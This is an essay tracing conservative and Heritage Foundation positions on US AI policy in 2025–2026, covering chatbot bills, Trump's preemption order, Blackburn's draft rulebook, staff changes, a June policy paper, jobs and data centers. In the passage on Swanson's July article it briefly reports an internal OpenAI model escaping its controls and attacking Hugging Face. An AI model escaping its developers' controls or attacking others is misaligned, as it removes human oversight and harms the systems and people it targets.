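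The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors rapid innovation, criticized the amended version in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*. ITIF's main complaint is that the bill gives parents no say. A mother could not let her son use a companion, whether he was 13 or 16, even if she thought it helped him practice talking to people. ITIF also objects that the bill leaves the patchwork of state laws in place.

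The Institute for Family Studies has replies to most of this. Jared Hayden, one of its analysts, argued in Compact that there isn't much of a patchwork of state laws. Eight states passed chatbot laws between 2023 and 2025, and he thinks they reflect a broad consensus. He also identified a gap in them. California's law, for example, restricts sexual content for users "known to be minors" but doesn't specify how a company would know. A company that never checks can plead ignorance, and mandatory age verification would remove that defense. This is the best argument for the age checks, and it explains why Hawley would keep them even though they reduce privacy.

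The institute's constitutional argument relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites. States may keep pornography from children, but teenagers have a right to hear most of what an AI companion says to them, so *Paxton* supports the ban on companions less than the institute suggests. It is stronger support for the rules on sexual content. Neither Hayden's argument nor the court case is an answer to ITIF's point about parents.

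### Cruz's alternative

Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which he introduced in 2026 with the Democrat Brian Schatz and others, would leave the decision to parents. A minor would need a parent's verified consent to open a chatbot account, and parents could monitor use through a family account. Teenagers without a family account would get the most protective settings, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). The bill would also ban targeted advertising based on minors' data.

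Heritage's earlier statements could support either approach, so its general commitment to the family doesn't show which bill it would prefer. When Heritage Action backed KOSA in 2024, it stressed that parents would "have the final say" over their child's account settings, which fits Cruz's bill better than Hawley's. But Tutor's comment on schools is closer to Hawley's reasoning.

The lists of supporters don't settle it either. The December release from Hawley's office names the Family Research Council and several other groups but not Heritage, though its list ends with "and more". Heritage is also missing from the endorsements in the House sponsors' announcement, *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). For Cruz's bill, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026) collects about twenty statements,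 none from Heritage or Heritage Action. A conservative group could back both bills. The American Principles Project urged Congress to pass the GUARD Act swiftly and also endorsed Cruz's bill.

### The December order

The senators were writing these bills while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI themselves. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, with Cruz and David Sacks at his side, as Hendrix reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025).

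A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump used indirect methods. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify objectionable state laws within 90 days. States with "onerous" laws could lose federal broadband money, the same threat Senate Republicans had used for the moratorium. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025). He asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to draft a preemption law for Congress. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that an earlier draft of the order had stalled amid opposition that included congressional Republicans, and that the final text put limits on the proposed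 law.

Hawley and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis opposed the order. The Institute for Family Studies had joined child-safety groups in asking Trump not to penalize states for regulating AI, as it explained in *Mr. President, It’s Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*.

Two of Heritage's lawyers were more cautious. In *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, Jipping and Malcolm (2025) accepted that a patchwork of state laws could burden startups and called a national framework "possible, even laudable", but they had doubts about the lawsuits. Congress had passed no AI law for the states to violate, so the task force would have to rely on the doctrine that bars states from interfering with interstate commerce even when Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court mainly applies that doctrine to laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders, and state AI laws treat both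 alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the court also refused to strike down a state law merely because it raised costs elsewhere.

If Malcolm and his co-author are right, many of the lawsuits would fail, and the threat to broadband money would matter more. They warned that a broad reading of "onerous" could stop states from using powers the Constitution reserves to them, and cited Texas's age checks as an example of a law worth protecting. Their article was milder than Cochrane's attack on the moratorium six months earlier, and they didn't ask Trump to withdraw the order. It carries some weight because Malcolm is a Heritage vice president, but it was still the two men's commentary in The Daily Signal.

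### The January letter and the rival coalitions

On January 28, 2026, more than forty organizations asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited time while it worked out a national framework. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) gives the full list of signatories, including Grover Norquist's Americans for Tax Reform, technology trade groups, about a dozen state free-market think tanks, and Adam Thierer for R Street. Neither Heritage nor Heritage Action signed.

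Heritage may not have been invited to sign the letter, so its missing signature doesn't prove that it was opposed. Still, the signatories wanted Congress to override the states first and write the federal rules later, an order Cochrane had objected to in 2025.

Nine days before the letter, Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, described four coalitions competing for Trump's attention: the tech right, the populists, the pro-family camp, and a national security group that opposed selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. Tim Estes, the AI entrepreneur who had spoken at NatCon, told her that everyone outside the tech right made up at least 80 percent of Trump's base, but he offered no poll to support the figure. Steve Bannon thought the tech right was the strongest coalition on paper because of its allies in the White House.

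Cochrane, still at Heritage, told Mitchell that the dispute was about human nature. People who think human beings are "completely material and ultimately programmable", he said, will have a different idea of flourishing from people who believe in both soul and body. His view underlies Heritage's January 2025 agenda and explains the quarrel over AI companions, since a machine can supply friendship if friendship is only a set of pleasant responses.

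But it doesn't explain much of the fight over state laws. R Street's case against the GUARD Act is based on free speech and parental authority, and a devout Christian could accept all of it. The Southern Baptists' policy arm endorsed Cruz's bill because it believes that parents, not government, should direct a child's upbringing. Jipping and Malcolm's argument about the commerce clause doesn't involve the soul.

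### Blackburn's single rulebook

Estes thought one bill, the Trump America AI Act, could unite every coalition except the technology donors. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium in July, outlined the bill on December 19, 2025. In *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), her office presented it as a way to write Trump's order into law. She told Mitchell that technology companies contacted her "every single day" to push back. She released a full draft in March 2026.

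The draft would combine many existing proposals into one federal rulebook. In *Four ‘C’heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, Cochrane and Michael Toscano count 17 titles. One would end Section 230 after two years. Others would adopt language from KOSA and the GUARD Act, let government and private parties sue over defective AI products, and require outside audits of AI systems for political bias. To receive federal incentives, data center operators would have to cover the higher electricity costs they cause.

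The jobs title would require large employers and federal agencies to report AI-related job losses to the Labor Department every quarter. The reports would give Congress better figures than it has now, but they would not prevent layoffs or retrain workers. Heritage has no recorded position on this title or on any separate Hawley bill on AI and jobs.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group that supports a single national standard, rejected the 291-page draft the day after its release. *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026) called Blackburn's approach heavy-handed and said it would take away the room AI needs to grow. Cochrane and Toscano answer that the liability rules largely follow existing state law and that voters want guardrails. The point about state law is stronger, because a popular rule can still slow a startup down. They also cite a poll in which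 voters opposed preempting state AI laws by three to one, which fits poorly with praise for a single federal rulebook.

The bill was still a discussion draft on April 22, 2026, when Blackburn's office listed its supporters in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). Heritage is not among the groups named, though this list also ends with "and more".

News reports have differed on whether Heritage belongs to the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition that backs both Blackburn's draft and the GUARD Act. The alliance started in March with plans to spend at least eight figures that year. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) listed Heritage as a member. Mitchell's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026), in The Daily Signal, did the same at first but now carries a correction stating that Heritage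 is not part of the alliance.

Blackburn's list also includes Cochrane, who called her draft the most comprehensive AI proposal to come before Congress. But he had left Heritage by then and endorsed the draft as a fellow at the Institute for Family Studies.

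## New staff and a new policy paper, 2026

Cochrane left soon after a much larger group of colleagues, who had fallen out with Heritage's leaders over a matter unrelated to AI. In October 2025, Kevin Roberts released a video defending the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, whom many on the right had condemned for a friendly interview with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Roberts later apologized to his staff for his choice of words. In December, more than a dozen employees, including leaders of the legal, economic and data teams, moved to former Vice President Mike Pence's think tank, according to *A rift in MAGA has top Heritage Foundation officials leaving to join* (McCammon, 2025).

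The video was only one cause. Zerofsky (2026), in *What the Crackup of the Heritage Foundation Says About the Post-Trump Right*, counted 293 departures since 2021 and described a long conflict between older analysts who believed in free trade and younger ones who supported Trump's tariffs. Roberts told her that some scholars in the legal and economics departments had been "used to getting their own way" and that it was good they had gone. Neither reporter gives AI as a reason for the dispute.

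The departures still affected Heritage's AI work. John Malcolm, who had just co-written the article doubting Trump's lawsuits against state AI laws, had headed its constitutional law institute. By Christmas, Heritage was looking for a new head, according to its *Heritage Welcomes New Experts and Leaders* (2025).

Roberts was also promoting a new mission, "Heritage 2.0". McKinnon (2025), in *What Will Bring About America’s Golden Age*, lists its four priorities as the American family, the dignity of work and the future of free enterprise, national security, and American heritage and citizenship. Roberts complained in the same speech that big companies in collusion with big government had come to dominate the free market. Although the free traders were leaving and Roberts was criticizing big companies, Heritage's technology work moved away from Steve Bannon's position.

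### Ball and Swanson

On March 10, 2026, the Heritage Foundation (2026) announced that Dean Ball was joining its technology center as a visiting fellow. Ball had advised the White House on AI and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a July 2025 program to speed up AI development. Heritage's executive vice president, Derrick Morgan, said Ball would help Heritage recognize "both the promise and the risks of AI" while making sure that America, not China, shaped the technology. Ball later joined OpenAI, where he is Head of Strategic Futures, according to Furman University's *AI in America*.

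Bret Swanson's appointment on June 1 mattered more because he took charge of the center. In its announcement, the Heritage Foundation (2026) described his career in free-market technology policy. He had run his own research firm since 2008, had been a fellow at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, and had spent ten years at the American Enterprise Institute, where he helped start the technology program. Kara Frederick, an earlier director, had become known for attacking Big Tech.

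Cochrane moved to the Institute for Family Studies between late January and late April. In an interview with his new colleague Toscano in *5 Questions With Family Studies*, he called the data held by Big Tech "a threat to the American family and the future of self-governance". Tutor, the other analyst who had attacked the moratorium, stayed at Heritage and now worked for Swanson.

### The June paper

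On June 23, Heritage published Swanson and Richards (2026), a research paper from the center, in *Technology and the Human Person*. Jay Richards had become vice president for social and domestic policy in December. Swanson and Richards sort opinion on AI along three axes and point out that few of these match the usual left-right division.

One axis is the pace of change. "Deflationists" think recent advances are modest, while "inflationists" think they are revolutionary. Another axis is whether the change is good. Transhumanists are at one end, and "Neo-Luddites", who see almost all new technology as harmful, are at the other. On safety, the paper contrasts accelerationists with effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Swanson and Richards call the effective altruists "secular doomers" who fear runaway machines and want governments to intervene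 aggressively.

They expect to find wise policy in the "Golden Mean" between such extremes, an idea that goes back to Aristotle's account of virtue. They don't always choose the midpoint. They favor "prudent inflationism" about the pace of change, taking the transformation seriously while avoiding hype. They also want "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards" for safety, but don't say what those would be.

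Where the middle lies depends on which positions are treated as the extremes. Hawley and Bannon want binding limits on AI because they worry about workers, children and concentrated power, but neither is a transhumanist, a Luddite or a secular doomer. These categories leave out the conservatives with whom Heritage most needs to reach agreement.

The paper is firmer about pausing AI development. Swanson and Richards argue that a pause would conflict with the need to stay ahead of China, which they think already rivals the United States in AI or comes a close second. That is a good objection to a pause that only Americans observe, but it doesn't apply to one that China also observes. They dismiss global controls as utopian without arguing the point.

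They also write that worries about safety "nearly ground AI to a halt" under Biden, and they repeat Andreessen's account of that administration's plans. But OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 while Biden was president, and its rivals soon released their own models.

Swanson and Richards don't fully side with the Trump administration, though. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, ruled out using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be able to use the AI for any lawful purpose. They note that the department could have stopped working with Anthropic but instead treated an American company as a hostile risk to its supply chain.

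The paper, subtitled *Developing a Policy Agenda for the Age of AI*, contains little policy. Swanson and Richards say they aim to describe the landscape, and they warn against the temptation to propose "something—anything". They end many of their themes with questions and take no position on any AI bill, not even the GUARD Act.

The paper carries a first-page notice that it should not be taken as "necessarily reflecting the views of The Heritage Foundation" or as an attempt to help or hinder a bill. Heritage routinely prints this notice on its research papers, so it isn't a sign that anyone there disagreed with this one. Zerofsky reports that Heritage had a "one-voice policy", under which staff settled their differences privately and presented a single view, although former employees told her that Roberts let favored colleagues ignore it. A research paper by a vice president and the center's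 director is therefore better evidence of Heritage's thinking than an opinion piece by an analyst, but it isn't an endorsement like the one Heritage gave the family agenda in January 2025.

### The letter for mandatory testing

A month before the paper came out, more than 60 self-described America First leaders made a much more definite request to the White House, asking that the government vet the most powerful AI systems before companies could release them. Bannon and Amy Kremer, chair of the group Humans First, were the best known, and more than 30 were pastors. Maginnis (2026), in *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority*, quotes Bannon as saying, "We must have mandatory testing and government approval."

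Swanson and Richards attribute this aggressive intervention to secular doomers, but here pastors were asking for it. It also goes further than Hawley's chatbot bill, which would punish companies for harming children but would not require them to get permission to release a model.

Maginnis, a fellow at the Family Research Council, shares the signatories' distrust of Silicon Valley but opposes their remedy. He argues that an agency that could approve AI systems would have power over speech and information, and would keep it when the other party took office. He reminds conservatives that the IRS once singled out Tea Party groups for extra scrutiny. His warning is persuasive against an agency that could reject a model over the opinions in its output, but less so against a narrow test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. He accepts that such misuse is a real concern.

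Swanson and Richards don't mention the letter. Their safeguards could include a test of that kind, but they don't commit to one in the paper.

### State laws, Big Tech and children

The biggest change from 2025 concerns state laws. Cochrane had considered the states' freedom to experiment an advantage when technology changes fast. Swanson and Richards draw nearly the opposite conclusion from that speed, arguing that AI changes far faster than legislatures can work. They are thankful that the federal system distributes power, but they warn that America would lose its advantage over competitors under a patchwork of "conflicting and ill-considered" state laws.

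They cite no state law that has slowed a developer, and they don't answer Bullock's finding that the burden so far was slight. They also don't ask Congress to override the states, whereas Cochrane had wanted it to stop other states from copying California and Colorado. Both would accept some limits on state regulation, but he worried more about losing good laws, while their main concern is that states will pass bad ones.

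Swanson and Richards make much the same accusation against Big Tech as Frederick did, saying that social media companies worked with governments on "the broadest and deepest censorship effort in American history". But they propose a different remedy. Cochrane and Tutor had wanted states to be able to restrain the companies by law, while Swanson and Richards ask conservatives to stop lurching between "obsequious cheerleading" and "screeds against 'Big Tech'", and hope that several competing AI systems will prevent a "woke AI monopoly".

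Heritage's concern for children has changed least. Swanson and Richards call the threats to children the most worrisome of all, and list addictive content, pornography and the loss of real relationships. They want more power for parents and "age-appropriate limits", but don't say whether the law should impose those limits. They don't discuss AI companions, although Tutor had written about them and Hawley was trying to ban them for minors.

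Swanson and Richards are more hopeful than Tutor about AI in schools. In the August 2025 comment opposing virtual tutors, the Heritage Foundation (2025) said that schools should help children build an attention span "independent from entertainment or gamified educational media". Swanson and Richards think AI could be the best educational tool ever created, and they look forward to an app that tutors children with "seemingly infinite patience". They add that AI will have failed children if it replaces reading, writing and learning multiplication tables. Tutor would agree with that, but she has not softened her view. The Daily Signal's *Annie Chestnut Tutor* page lists a recent article in which she and Emma Maslar urge more schools to follow Los Angeles in cutting screen time, even for educational purposes.

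### Jobs

The June paper discusses jobs more fully than Heritage's 2025 articles did. Cochrane had raised job losses mainly as a reason to let states act. Swanson and Richards, like Andreessen, start from productivity. They expect AI and robots to raise it, perhaps by a historic amount, and hope Americans will use the time saved for better work, family, leisure and worship.

They then compare AI with globalization, which made the country richer but hurt some industries and towns far more than others. They admit that conservatives "did not do a great job" of foreseeing or softening this harm. Free-market writers don't often concede so much, and the admission supports part of Bannon's argument because it implies that growth alone did not protect factory towns.

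Swanson and Richards still want the growth AI could bring. They consider health care, for example, bloated and a heavy burden on families and employers. AI could make it cheaper, but only by disrupting the work of millions of people. They accept that some jobs "will or even should disappear", and they wonder whether politically powerful industries will allow it. They ask how to help workers adjust but propose nothing, though even the January 2025 declaration that Roberts signed had called for spending on retraining.

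They also reject the future that Elon Musk predicts, in which few people need to work and the government pays everyone a basic income. They think such a future would "almost certainly" be dystopian because meaningful work matters so much to human happiness. They find it more plausible that work will change radically without disappearing.

This is an argument about what would be good for people, not evidence of what employers will do. If companies came to need far fewer workers, Swanson and Richards would have to choose between protecting jobs they think should disappear and paying people who have no work. The problem is easier for Bannon because he is willing to slow the technology down.

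The evidence from 2026 doesn't fully support either side. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. But the title of their study begins "No Widespread Displacement". Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else may explain part of the decline. Most of the exposed jobs are in offices, which fits Hawley's warning about entry-level white-collar work better than Bannon's claim about the working class.

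In July, more than 200 economists and AI experts called for action on the disruption AI could cause. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. He also doubts that AI will raise productivity much. If he is right on both points, workers would suffer the harms of creative destruction without the boom that Swanson and Richards expect in return.

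In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Swanson (2026) listed the economists' letter among misguided responses to AI and complained that it did not define its "guardrails." His own paper did not define its safeguards either. He argued that AI creates both software and blue-collar jobs, and noted that the country is short of electricians. That is a fair reply to Bannon for now, but much of the work on a data center ends when the building is finished.

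### Data centers and federal control since July 2026

Heritage's writers came to disagree most openly with the populists over data centers. Hawley was among the politicians calling for some federal limit on building them, according to the Cato Institute. Heritage's writers wanted more data centers and faster construction.

On July 21, 2026, Dorsey and Wagoner reported in *Slowing Data Center Construction Signals the Need for Pro-Growth Reforms* that at least 54 local moratoriums on data center construction had passed and that legislators in 12 states had proposed statewide ones. They thought noise, water use and electricity prices deserved attention case by case, but that blanket bans would drive investment to states with more predictable rules, such as Texas and Florida. They also wanted a permanent version of a tax break that lets companies deduct the whole cost of a building at once instead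 of over as many as 39 years. The current tax break requires companies to start building before 2029.

Texas soon became a poor example. In August, its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers until the state finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). New York had already put a one-year pause on permits for the largest facilities.

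Jason Hayes, an energy researcher at Heritage, took voters' complaints about electricity bills more seriously. In *Texans Can Have Data Centers and Affordable Energy Too*, Hayes and Twyford (2026) cited a poll in which 56 percent of Texans opposed new data centers in their community. They argued that data centers should pay for the power, transmission lines and substations they need, and praised a Texas law that makes large users fund their grid connections. Marsha Blackburn's draft bill contains a similar idea. This approach would probably satisfy people who are worried about their electricity bills, but not those who dislike AI itself.

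Swanson's July article went further on federal control of AI models than the paper he had published five weeks earlier. He criticized the White House for bypassing its own executive order in June and imposing export controls on Anthropic's leading model. He suspected that Anthropic, which had warned about the dangers of its own products, might be getting the regulation it wanted, with rules that protect one or two leading companies and shut out newcomers. He called a partnership between government and "Big AI" in the name of safety "the ultimate threat". This argument is close to Andreessen and Horowitz's theory of the government-protected cartel and recalls Roberts's complaint about big companies and big government.

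Swanson added that two new open-source Chinese models nearly matched the best American ones at a lower price. If so, people could soon get similar abilities elsewhere even if an American model were blocked. He also argued that good AI can defeat bad AI. As an example, he cited the AI platform Hugging Face, which used one of the Chinese models to repel an attack by an internal OpenAI model that had escaped its controls. Bannon could cite the same incident in favor of mandatory testing, since an American company had failed to contain its own model.

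Tutor took a different line on regulation the same week. Meta had introduced a tool that let people make AI images from public Instagram accounts, which were all included by default, and had withdrawn the tool after an outcry. In *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*, Tutor (2026) accepted that the market had worked this time but wrote that consumers might not be so lucky again. She wanted "meaningful guardrails", including the data privacy protections that Congress has yet to pass. Three days later, Swanson wrote that the best regulation is often robust competition, because customers will choose companies that respect their privacy.

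By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the AI publication Transformer. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Swanson's objection in July to rules that entrench the leading companies would apply directly to that bill, though his article wasn't about it.
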